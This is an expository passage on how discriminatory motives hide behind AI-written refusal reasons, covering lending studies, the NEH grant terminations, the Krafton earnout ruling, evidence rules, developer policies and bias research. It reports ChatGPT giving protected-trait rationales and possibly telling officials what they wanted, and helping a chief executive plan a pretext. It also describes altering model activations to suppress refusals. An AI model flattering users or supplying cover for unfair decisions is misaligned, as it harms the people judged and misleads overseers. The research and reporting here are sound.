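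*Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains how examiners should assess the bank's answers. A bank may defend a close decision if the applicants had different strengths that reasonable underwriters could weigh differently, but not if its staff counted those strengths for only one group. Examiners should be sceptical of a "gut feeling" unless the loan officer can point to something specific about the applicant's creditworthiness. A bank that blames random inconsistency has to produce evidence that similar applicants from the disadvantaged group benefited from it about as often.

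These questions are useful for examining a reason written by a chatbot. A model can easily describe two similar files as a close call, but it would have to describe the same strengths in both, and an examiner can check whether it did.

Small numbers limit this method too. The handbook normally advises against a comparison with fewer than five refusals in one group or fewer than 20 approvals in the other. However, the OCC tells examiners to treat any clear instance of potential disparate treatment as an apparent violation, even if it involves only two files.

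Statistics and file comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam*, Calem and Longhofer (2000) studied an actual examination of a large mortgage lender and recommended combining the two methods. Regression can find a gap among thousands of applications, and the files can reveal a tainted debt ratio or an unrecorded guarantor.

### What recorded mortgage reasons reveal

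Mortgage lenders must tell the government why they refused each application, which gives researchers an unusually large collection of stated reasons to compare with applicants' finances. Lenders choose from a list that includes debt, credit history and collateral, or pick "other" and write their own reason.

Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024), in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities*, examined the reasons lenders gave for refusing conventional mortgages from 2018 to 2021. The researchers compared refused applicants with similar incomes, credit scores, debt ratios and loans. Lenders cited the debt ratio 2.5 percentage points more often for Black applicants than for white applicants, even after the researchers controlled for the ratio itself. Lenders were also 11.6% more likely to cite credit history for Black applicants, and about 36% more likely to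 cite unverifiable information for Asian and Latino applicants. They cited inadequate collateral more often for white applicants.

Lenders gave "other" as a reason in 15.5% of refusals. After adjustment, they used it 10% more often for Black applicants, 16% more often for Asian applicants and 21% more often for Latino applicants than for white applicants. Some written explanations referred to particular loan programmes, but many were variations on a stock sentence saying that the lender did not grant credit on the terms requested, which gives an investigator nothing to test.

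Bhutta and colleagues examined the reasons lenders gave for refusals that neither applicants' finances nor the software's recommendation could explain. Lenders attributed a substantial share of these to incomplete applications or unverifiable information. They also cited credit history and debt for many of the unexplained refusals of Black applicants, although the researchers had already controlled closely for credit scores and debt ratios. The researchers write that some of the stated reasons "raise suspicions".

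The two studies appear to disagree about incomplete applications, but they looked at different sets of applicants. Horowitz and colleagues studied only applicants whom lenders had refused, and found that lenders cited this reason no more often for minority applicants than for similar white ones. Bhutta and colleagues counted refusals among everyone who applied. If a lender refuses one group more often, incomplete files can account for the same share of refusals in both groups and still cause more refusals in that group.

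Neither study proves that the reasons were pretexts. A credit score doesn't capture everything in a credit history, and two people with the same total debt may differ in how much of it is for housing. Lenders can also report just one reason when several mattered. Horowitz and colleagues compared only refused applicants, but a consistency test would also need the people whom the same lender approved despite similar debts. Bank examiners can obtain those files, and Bhutta and colleagues suggest looking more closely at lenders that cite credit history more often when refusing minority applicants than when refusing white applicants with identical scores.

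### Why detecting AI-written text doesn't help

Software that detects AI-written text cannot identify cover reasons, even if it makes no mistakes. Getting help with a letter is lawful and common, and a landlord with an honest reason may want a more polite way to put it. A landlord who is hiding discrimination can also write the letter without AI.

Suppose 5% of refusal letters are pretexts, and that people use AI to write 70% of those and 60% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 letters, a perfect detector of AI writing would flag 35 pretexts and 570 honest letters. A flagged letter would have a 5.8% chance of being a pretext, barely higher than the 5% for all letters. These figures are invented, but the detector would be informative about pretext only if dishonest decision-makers used AI much more often than honest ones. Knowing that a model wrote a letter may still be useful if it leads an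 investigator to ask for the prompt.

### Audits of the model or its explanations

Testing the model alone also misses a user's motive. If a landlord refuses applicants from one ethnic group and has a chatbot write the rejection letters, the chatbot may still pass an audit because changing the applicant's name in the request doesn't change the letter.

A clean audit result is limited evidence even when the model does make the decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports paired tests on eight models that are now outdated. It warns that a system that deletes names before rating applicants would pass a test that changes only names, although other details could still reveal an applicant's group and affect the rating. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit comparing how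 often the tool selects people from each group. According to the paper, the law imposes no further duty if the audit finds a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Researchers found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Auditors can instead ask a company to explain its decisions, but this works badly if the company chooses the explanation. As described earlier, fairwashed explanations usually still match the real system when an auditor tests them on new people. Aïvodji and colleagues also cite work by Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan showing that a dishonest company can always explain a single decision in a way that hides its use of a discriminatory feature, and nothing in that decision would contradict the explanation.

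A company's explanations for several decisions can contradict each other. But an auditor who can request only a few explanations may never find a contradiction, and a company that chooses which files to provide can leave out those that would reveal one. Other researchers cited by Aïvodji and colleagues have shown that a company can make a biased system look fair by disclosing a carefully selected sample of its data. The investigator therefore needs to choose the files for a consistency test, including those of people the company accepted.

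### Letting a model compare the reasons

A person can compare 20 refusal letters with the files of accepted tenants, but a company with 1,000 refusals and 4,000 acceptances has 4 million possible pairs. If the reasons are in prose, somebody first has to turn each one into a rule. A language model could do this by extracting the criterion and any threshold from each letter. Ordinary software could then find every applicant who failed the same criterion and compare their refusal rates by group, and a person would examine the worst mismatches.

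Two studies described earlier support parts of this plan. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model to help check explanations, and Arcuschin and colleagues used models to help search for biases. Both ran controlled experiments in which they could rerun the system that made the decisions. An investigator with a landlord's old letters can't do that, so their results don't establish how well a model would find pretexts in real files.

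Random mistakes by the checking model would mostly make discrimination harder to find. In the landlord example, suppose that 10 of the 100 applicants the model counted as low-scoring in each group actually had scores above 650. If the landlord refused only 5% of people with adequate scores, the measured gap would shrink from 30 points to 27, and z from 4.3 to 3.9.

Mistakes that affect one group more than the other are worse. Suppose a landlord treats both groups alike, refusing 45% of people below the threshold and 5% of those above it. The model classifies everyone in one group correctly, but 30% of the people it places below the threshold in the other group are actually above it. The measured refusal rates for people classified as below the threshold would then be 45% and 33%. With 1,000 such people in each group, z would be about 5.5, which would look like strong evidence of discrimination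 even though there was none. Adding more files would only make the false result look more certain. This is a realistic risk, since one model that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested was wrong about the main factor more often for women than for men.

Hiding names from the checking model would remove one source of bias, and reviewing a random sample from each group by hand would show whether the model's error rates differ between groups. Vague reasons would remain a problem, because neither a model nor a person can turn "not the right fit" into a rule. The investigator could still count how often each group receives an untestable reason, as Horowitz and colleagues did with "other".

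## Prompts and drafts as evidence

A landlord with a single flat will never refuse enough applicants for a statistical test of discrimination. But if that landlord asked a chatbot for a reason to give, the conversation may be evidence about that one refusal. Thinking up an excuse leaves no record, but asking a chatbot for one means typing the request, usually into a service that saves it with the date and the replies.

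### What a saved conversation can reveal

Such a record would help the 58-year-old who applied to manage warehouse planning. The hiring manager chose a younger man on March 5 and had a chatbot write the rejection memo on March 12. If the conversation shows that the manager uploaded only the applicant's résumé and the job advertisement, and that the chatbot first brought up her limited software experience, her lawyer can argue that her limited experience played no part in the March 5 decision.

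A remark about her age in the prompt would be much stronger evidence, because it would point directly to the motive. Discarded drafts could help her too. If an early draft criticised her for never having led a remote team, and the manager told the model that the new man hadn't either but kept the criticism, that would be good evidence that the manager held only her to that standard.

The same record could also help the employer. If the manager had told the chatbot that the candidate struggled with interview questions about the software, the concern would clearly have come from the manager rather than the chatbot. The employer would still have to explain the interview note that she knew the software.

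An honest manager with a real but vague concern about an applicant might ask a chatbot to list the applicant's weaknesses just to find the right words, and a jury might mistake this for a search for an excuse. A prompt is good evidence of what someone wanted when they typed it, but weaker evidence of why they made a decision a week earlier.

### One question about a thousand grants

The largest public example so far comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). In March 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, arrived to carry out executive orders against spending on "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Neither had experience with grants. NEH employees had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium or low connection to DEI, or none ("N/A"). Justin Fox, one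 of the two DOGE staff members, used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those marked "N/A".

According to McMahon, the judge in the case, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters, or about 20 words.

The wording made a "yes" likely, since almost any project about history or culture relates to diversity in some way. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications, so ChatGPT's answers were based on summaries. ChatGPT also gave its explanation after the "Yes". Because a language model writes its text from beginning to end, the explanation could justify that answer but can't have helped the model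 reach it.

Some of ChatGPT's reasons made little sense. It linked a whaling museum's new exhibition to DEI because the museum wanted the exhibition to be "inclusive". It linked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the work would celebrate the period's architecture and culture. It summarised a history project on how the plastics industry influenced city governments, then added "#DEI" without explaining the connection.

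Other reasons referred directly to protected characteristics. ChatGPT classified a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox defended that answer in his testimony, saying that the film was "focused on a singular race". McMahon found hundreds of grants that ChatGPT had classified as DEI solely because they involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait.

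McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answers the officials wanted and produced them. That is possible, but her opinion cites no test of it, such as asking the same question in neutral terms. The words "at all" could by themselves explain many of the answers.

### An open criterion

The officials made no secret of their criterion, so this was not a classic pretext. The executive orders told agencies to end DEI grants. DOGE later announced on X that it had cancelled the grants and that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". In court, the government admitted that it had ended grants because it thought they promoted DEI. The case is an example of unchecked adoption, in which officials set a criterion and accept a model's reasons for applying it.

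The letters to grant holders cited the agency's priorities, the President's agenda and an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, but didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. They carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, although DOGE had written and sent them. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons on the spreadsheet. He had emailed DOGE to ask it to spare grants whose listed reason showed no connection to DEI, while conceding that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

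The method became public only because of a court order. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, because a court reviewing an agency's decision must judge the reasons the agency actually relied on. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. In March, the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, filed some of these along with testimony from both DOGE staff members (ACLS, 2026).

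The ChatGPT answers were easy to study because Fox had put them in a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale". If he had sorted the grants by reading the descriptions himself, the plaintiffs would still have had his list of search terms, which included "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". Otherwise, they might have had only a list of cancelled projects and his later account of why he chose them.

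### The government's "chosen instrument"

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this in May 2026, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected it, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. Like Steckler in the Autofit case, she would not let people disown a text they had requested and used.

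She also found no evidence of meaningful review. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which suggested that a person checked them before the final decision. But neither he nor the government could identify any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. When an employer says that a manager reviewed a model's recommendations, it is useful to ask whether the manager ever overruled the model. A manager who never did may have agreed with it every time, but should at least be able to describe how they checked.

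McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Her holding most relevant to discrimination law was that they also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. She rejected the government's claim that it had not classified anything by protected characteristics, based on the search terms and ChatGPT's written reasons, some of which Fox had endorsed under oath.

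The equal protection ruling is probably the easiest part to attack, because the officials sorted projects by subject, not grant holders by race or sex. A white historian of the Colfax Massacre could lose a grant while a Black scholar of Victorian poetry kept one. But treating work as less worthy because it concerns Black people is hard to separate from a judgment about Black people.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is now considering the question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The group points out that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". In ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, the plaintiffs say they are pursuing their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia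 reported in June that the NEH had begun restoring the grants.

### A chief executive asks for a strategy

The grants case involved an open criterion. A March 2026 ruling from Delaware concerned something closer to a classic pretext, although the case was a contract dispute and nobody alleged discrimination.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It also promised an *earnout*, an extra payment that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, with the payment capped at $250 million. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its president, Ted Gill, in control of its operations. Krafton could dismiss them only for specified causes, such as intentional dishonesty.

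In May 2025 the studio was about to release an early version of *Subnautica 2*, the sequel to its most successful game. Krafton's finance staff forecast that the earnout would come to $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, worried that paying it would make him look like a "pushover". A colleague, Maria Park, warned him that if Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, it would probably still owe the money and they might sue.

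Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which replied that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He kept using ChatGPT and formed an internal task force at its suggestion. ChatGPT also drew up a strategy in case the two sides could not reach a deal. It advised Krafton to present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust, secure control of the game's publishing, and prepare material for its legal defence. Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. On July 1 it dismissed all three leaders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

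Other records made that reason hard to believe. Park had told Kim that the game was not "in such bad shape", and another Krafton employee had written that people seemed to be making excuses not to pay. After the studio's former shareholders sued, Krafton stopped citing the game's condition and said instead that the founders had secretly abandoned their jobs and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data.

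In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) rejected both new reasons and wrote that Krafton "went searching for a pretext". The founders had cut back their work, Cleveland to about four hours a week, but Krafton had known about their new roles for months. The three were wrong to download the data, but they did it to protect the studio from a takeover, kept the files confidential and later returned them. Will found no intentional dishonesty in any of this.

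Will put Gill back in charge and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. She did not reinstate the founders because they had held only limited roles before their dismissal. She left damages for a later stage.

### What the Krafton case shows about motive

Krafton's case was weak largely because of the order of events. Its finance staff forecast a huge payment, its chief executive looked for a way to avoid it, ChatGPT supplied a strategy built around the game's quality, and Krafton then dismissed the leaders, citing quality. A reason planned in advance can still be true, and the game may really have been unfinished. But when the plan begins with the payment, it is hard to argue that quality was why Krafton dismissed them.

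Will also applied two rules that limit when a company can change its reasons for a dismissal, and Krafton satisfied neither. Under the *mend-the-hold* doctrine, a company generally can't defend a dismissal with a reason it knew about at the time but did not give. If it discovers misconduct only after the dismissal, it must show that it would have dismissed the person for that misconduct alone.

The rule about misconduct discovered later comes from an age discrimination case, *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995). In such cases, the misconduct can reduce what a successful claimant recovers, but it does not excuse the discrimination. An employer that rejects a 58-year-old because of her age can't escape liability by finding a false entry on her résumé during the lawsuit.

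A discrimination claimant would have a harder task than the studio's shareholders did, because the contract required Krafton to prove that it had cause, while US discrimination law requires the claimant to prove an unlawful motive. Proof that Krafton wanted to save up to $250 million would also have helped the company against a discrimination claim, because a wish to avoid a payment, like the personal hostility in *Hicks*, can explain a pretext without reference to race, sex or age. A saved conversation helps a discrimination claimant only if it connects the decision to a protected characteristic, or rules out enough other explanations for a jury to infer that connection.

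### "Not in the rooms where it happened"

People usually don't have records of prompts and drafts when they first go to court. Twenty-six people whom Meta had selected for layoffs asked a federal judge in July 2026 to stop the company from finalising their dismissals. They alleged that Meta had used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to dismiss and had targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Meta denies discriminating against them.

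Judge William Orrick refused to block the dismissals. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) reported that he identified a basic problem for the plaintiffs, who "were not in the rooms where it happened". They could say who had lost their jobs, but not how Meta had made the list or what part any AI tool had played. Orrick ruled only on whether to stop the dismissals at once, and as of late July no court had decided whether Meta discriminated.

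The humanities plaintiffs were once in a similar position. When they asked for an early order in 2025, McMahon thought they were likely to win on their free speech claim but had not shown that DOGE had probably exceeded its authority. They did not yet have details of DOGE's role, and the ChatGPT evidence had not come out. After the government produced the missing documents, she ruled for them on both points.

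The Meta plaintiffs may not get the same opportunity. They had signed agreements to settle workplace disputes through *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Arbitrators often allow less exchange of documents than courts do. According to Reuters, the plaintiffs can't bring a class action, and the process is confidential. If one of them proved that a tool discriminated, a colleague with the same complaint might have to prove it again.

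Secrecy also makes it hard to know how often employers misuse these tools. Many lawyers predicted a wave of lawsuits over AI at work, but it hasn't arrived yet. That could mean that employers discriminate less than critics feared, but it could also mean that workers rarely learn how the tools affected them and that many can't sue in open court.

### How long decision-makers must keep records

A claimant can obtain a prompt only if it still exists. American law has no general rule for chatbot conversations, so they fall under older rules about personnel and credit files.

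| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employment rules, private employers | Personnel records, including those about hiring, promotion and dismissal | 1 year from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
| Federal employment rules, state and local governments | Similar records | 2 years |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Applications, information used to evaluate them, and the notice of refusal | 25 months after the lender gives notice |
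| Regulation B, most business credit | Similar records | 12 months after the lender gives notice |
| California employment rules | Personnel records, selection criteria and automated-decision data | 4 years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |

Employers and lenders must keep records for longer once a dispute begins. An employer that learns of a discrimination charge must keep all relevant records until the case is over, and Regulation B imposes a similar duty on lenders that know they are under investigation.

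A conversation in which a manager asks a chatbot to rank applicants is a record about hiring, so it fits the federal employment rule fairly well. Under Regulation B, the timing matters more. If a loan officer asks a chatbot whether to approve someone, the answer is information used to evaluate the application. If the officer has already refused the applicant and only wants a reason for the refusal letter, the lender could argue that nobody used the conversation to evaluate the application. The lender would still have to keep the letter, but perhaps not the prompt that produced it.

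The California rule, in force since October 1, 2025, is the clearest about AI. It defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. Employers must keep such a system's inputs and outputs for four years. The same duty covers other records about employment practices that affect an applicant, so an employer would be unwise to delete a manager's chatbot conversation on the ground that the chatbot only wrote up an earlier decision and didn't help make it.

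Some record-retention periods can end before the deadline to sue. A borrower generally has five years to bring a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the lender may lawfully delete the file after 25 months if no dispute has arisen. A worker often has four years to bring a race claim under Section 1981, but the employer has to keep its records for only one. People who wait to see whether a pattern emerges, or who don't suspect anything until a colleague tells them about a similar refusal, may find that the best evidence is gone.

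Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, federal courts expect both sides to preserve relevant electronic records, even if they would normally be deleted. If one side loses records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But it can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the side that lost them meant to deprive the other of them. An employer that carelessly let its system delete old chats will therefore face milder consequences than a manager who deleted them on receiving a complaint.

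### Whether a conversation with a chatbot is privileged

An employer may also try to keep a surviving conversation out of court. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between people and their lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The *work-product* rule protects material prepared because of a lawsuit. In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether these protections cover conversations with a chatbot.

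In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York considered documents that a financial executive had created with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The executive knew that prosecutors were investigating him, so he used Claude to work through his possible defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality, and the executive's lawyers had not told him to use it. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

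In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employer wanted records of how a former employee, representing herself in an employment case, had used AI for the lawsuit. A magistrate judge in Michigan protected her ChatGPT material as work product. The judge did not think she had given up that protection by typing her thoughts into a program, because that was not the same as showing them to her opponent.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Warner was doing her own legal work, while the executive had lawyers and acted without their instructions. They still differ on how much it matters that a chatbot company can see what users type, and neither binds other courts.

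Neither ruling is much help to a manager who asks a chatbot for a rejection letter in the ordinary course of business, because the manager isn't consulting a lawyer and no lawsuit is expected. If the applicant later complains and the company's lawyers use an AI tool to prepare its response, those prompts and drafts may well be protected. The earliest conversations are therefore the hardest to keep from a claimant, and they usually reveal the most about motive.

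Claimants can expect their own chatbot conversations to be treated as evidence too. An applicant who asks a chatbot whether she could have been rejected because of her age, and adds that she probably wasn't qualified anyway, may have to give that conversation to the employer.

### Deleted chats, personal accounts and local models

Kim admitted at the Krafton trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout. Part of that one survived because he had sent Park a Slack message complaining about ChatGPT's answer. He had also shared ChatGPT's later strategy with another executive. A landlord who works alone and deletes a chat has no colleagues whose messages might reveal it. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a copy for a while, but a claimant who doesn't know about the chat has no reason to ask for it.

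If the hiring manager used a chatbot through a personal account on their own phone, the employer can search its own systems and truthfully report that it found nothing. Courts differ on when an employer has enough control over an employee's personal account to be required to produce its contents. The applicant's lawyer may need to ask the manager under oath which tools they used, then demand the conversation directly from the manager. If the manager pasted the chatbot's output into a company document, the document may contain a trace of the text's creation, but not the prompt.

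Even a complete record may contain nothing incriminating, because a landlord can ask for a letter about income without mentioning ethnicity. The record would show when the landlord asked for the letter, and perhaps that the landlord suggested income as the reason. People who know that courts can read their prompts also have a reason to word them carefully, so the absence of a prejudiced remark is only weak evidence of good faith.

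A landlord can keep prompts out of other companies' records by running an open-weight model, such as Mistral Small, on a home computer. The software may save a history on the computer, and a specialist might recover it after deletion, but a court is unlikely to order such a search without some reason to think it would find evidence. The applicant would then have only the letter, the landlord's testimony and any evidence in other tenants' files.

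## What developers and vendors owe

A company that runs a commercial chatbot could try to stop it from writing cover reasons when, for example, a landlord asks for a refusal letter. This is difficult because rejection letters are ordinary office work and the model has only what the user types or uploads. A request for cover can look exactly like an honest one, in which case even a more capable model couldn't tell them apart.

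What a model can reasonably do therefore depends on how much the user reveals.

### A request that states the motive

Suppose a landlord tells a chatbot that they are refusing an applicant because of her ethnicity, and asks for a letter giving another reason. Any other reason would be a pretext, so the chatbot should refuse to write the letter. It can explain that the decision is probably unlawful and offer to help the landlord reassess the application against written criteria.

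When a landlord wants to reject an applicant because of their ethnicity and asks a model for a pretext, a polite refusal letter that leaves out the ethnicity would provide one. The same omission works tolerably well in an advertisement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn and adds "No white people". The recommended answer declines to include the exclusion and drafts a friendly advertisement without it. White readers can then reply, although the user may still turn them away.

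Refusing to write cover reasons slightly hinders honest users. A trainer may want a sample letter for a course on discrimination. An employee whose boss has ordered such a letter needs to know that the order may be unlawful, and a bare refusal doesn't tell them that. The law also allows some decisions based on protected characteristics. For example, a women's refuge may in some places insist on a female counsellor. If the model offers to write a letter stating the actual reason, the refuge loses nothing, because it can give that reason openly, but few landlords who want to hide discrimination would accept the offer.

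A model shouldn't treat every mention of a protected characteristic as evidence of a discriminatory motive. A manager who writes that a 58-year-old applicant lacked software experience has mentioned her age, perhaps carelessly, but hasn't suggested that it counted against her.

### A request for reasons after the decision

A week after choosing someone else, the manager who rejected the warehouse planner gave a chatbot the planner's résumé and the job advertisement and asked for written reasons for the rejection. The manager did not mention a motive, and an honest manager who had trouble putting a fair judgment into words might have typed the same request.

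A model that refused all such requests would be useless for much of human resources work. But if it simply complied, it would pick weaknesses out of the file whether or not they had influenced the manager's decision. That is bad for honest users too. A manager who rejected someone for a poor interview answer could end up signing a memo about remote teams instead, and then have to defend it under oath.

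A better response is to ask what the manager based the decision on, and to draft from the answer. An honest manager can answer in a sentence or two. One who lies will have supplied the false reason and can't later blame the chatbot for making it up.

The model could also write a letter that gives no reason. This is often lawful and avoids inventing one, but it deprives applicants of honest feedback they would have learned from. It also doesn't work when someone is entitled to reasons, such as a credit applicant, or insists on them, as the warehouse manager's human resources department did.

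### A request that comes with notes

Suppose the manager also uploads the interview notes from March 3. The model can then use only reasons that appear in them. The notes record that the applicant knew the software and was good with suppliers, and they include a question about how long she would stay. Nothing in them supports a memo about limited software experience. The model could point this out and prompt the manager for any other record from before the decision.

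The question about how long she would stay is harder. If the model silently drops it, the memo hides a possible sign of age bias. If the model flags it as legally risky, an honest manager may reconsider the decision, but a dishonest one learns what to leave out. Asking what the manager meant seems the best response. If the applicant had mentioned plans to move abroad in the autumn, the memo can record that. If the manager meant that she was close to retirement, he or she has stated a discriminatory motive, and the model should refuse.

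A letter that sticks to the notes will often contain little detail, and small employers who keep no notes will get less help. Notes are also an imperfect safeguard, because a chatbot can't tell whether the manager wrote them at the time of the events or ten minutes ago, and genuine notes can record a biased supervisor's opinion.

### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules that bear on these requests without settling them.

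In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to help a business act illegally against the people using its service, for example through "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". That protects a job applicant chatting with an employer's Claude-based recruiter. The applicant in the landlord's letter isn't a user, so she has to rely on the broader instruction to weigh harm to third parties. Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that works best overall. A stated bad purpose can be a reason to withhold help that Claude would otherwise give. These instructions favour refusing the first request and helping with the second, but they don't specify whether helping means supplying reasons or asking the user for them.

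Honesty rules don't resolve this. Anthropic's mainly concern what Claude itself sincerely asserts, and the assertions in a letter the landlord signs are the landlord's. OpenAI similarly defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The companies' usage policies, which bind customers, focus on automation. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, forbids automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm people's rights. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review Claude's recommendations on such matters in consumer-facing products. These rules address the adoption of a model's output without checking, although they leave much open about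 what counts as a review. They don't cover a landlord who made the decision personally, because a person was in charge throughout. General bans on illegal use cover that landlord, but they give the model no way to detect the illegal use.

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", a phrase that could cover a company using a chatbot to justify thousands of discriminatory refusals. Under the spec, models should also comply with limited requests to paraphrase or polish a user's text, even when they would not be allowed to write the same content from scratch. A user who wants better wording for their own reason therefore has a stronger claim to help than one who wants the model to supply the reason. OpenAI concedes that a model will often lack the context to judge whether someone is misusing it.

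Another example in the same document shows how hard it is for a developer to track discrimination law. A user wants a roommate advertisement that says "No parents", and the recommended answer includes the phrase. The Fair Housing Act protects families with children, but a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the Act does not govern the choice of a roommate, so the advertisement may be lawful. The same words would probably be unlawful in an advertisement for a whole flat, and a model that learned from the example to treat parents as an unprotected group could get that case wrong.

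OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. These values conflict when a landlord asks for a refusal letter, because faithfulness to the landlord's intent favours writing it, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Under a new subsection on context, models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user intends. A model might therefore question a landlord who asks for a refusal letter the day after complaining about an ethnic group, when it would not question another landlord.

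The update changed less than the new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority among instructions fundamentally the same. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a manager asking for reasons after making a decision. The closest guidance may be OpenAI's warning, which Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning is a reason for the model to ask what the decision was based on instead of assuming a good or bad motive.

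### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how often language models write cover reasons for discrimination, whether the user states the motive or hides it. Several related studies suggest what might go wrong.

*SpecEval* (2025) checks whether models follow their own developers' published rules. It extracts individual rules from a document, generates prompts that test each one, and uses a model to judge the answers. A developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules when judged by another of its models, but the study found significant gaps. Even passing this test would be weak evidence that a model handles refusal letters well, because a judge that has learned to approve of removing a discriminatory phrase might also approve of a neutral letter that hides the motive.

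Models also refuse openly hateful requests more often when they target some groups than when they target others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) filled in 800 requests for harmful text with each of 41 groups, making 32,800 prompts for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religions, refusals were most common for requests targeting Jews and Muslims, relatively rare for Christians and atheists, and least common for Taoists. Mexicans were consistently among the most protected nationalities, and Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least. Transgender people generally got more protection than other men and women, although GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

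One prompt asked for an essay on why Canadians shouldn't have significant roles in technology firms, and the model added a disclaimer and wrote it. If the same unevenness extends to refusal letters, a landlord who admits to disliking Canadians might get a cover reason more easily than one who admits to disliking Mexicans. But the prompts asked for openly demeaning text. A polite letter about income isn't demeaning, so a model trained to recognise insults might miss requests for cover whoever the target is. The three models are also old by now.

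A model's refusal to compare groups is weak evidence of how it would treat applicants if it were making the decision. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with questions such as which nationality is most likely to produce a strong job candidate. Models normally decline to answer these. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make refusals less likely, group preferences appeared in every model family tested. For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose Americans as strong job candidates about nine times as often as an even split would predict.

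Altering a model in this way might create biases instead of revealing them. To check, the researchers ran a standard bias test on Llama 3.1 8B before and after the change, and most scores moved only slightly. A forced choice between nationalities, with no information about any candidate, is very different from screening résumés. Still, the result means a vendor shouldn't advertise a hiring tool as fair just because the underlying model refuses to rank ethnic groups.

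Developers have sometimes tested their models' decisions directly. An early example is Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which put 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision to Claude 2.0, including job offers, mortgages and a rental application. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to make 9,450 questions. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. When names replaced explicit statements of race and gender, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

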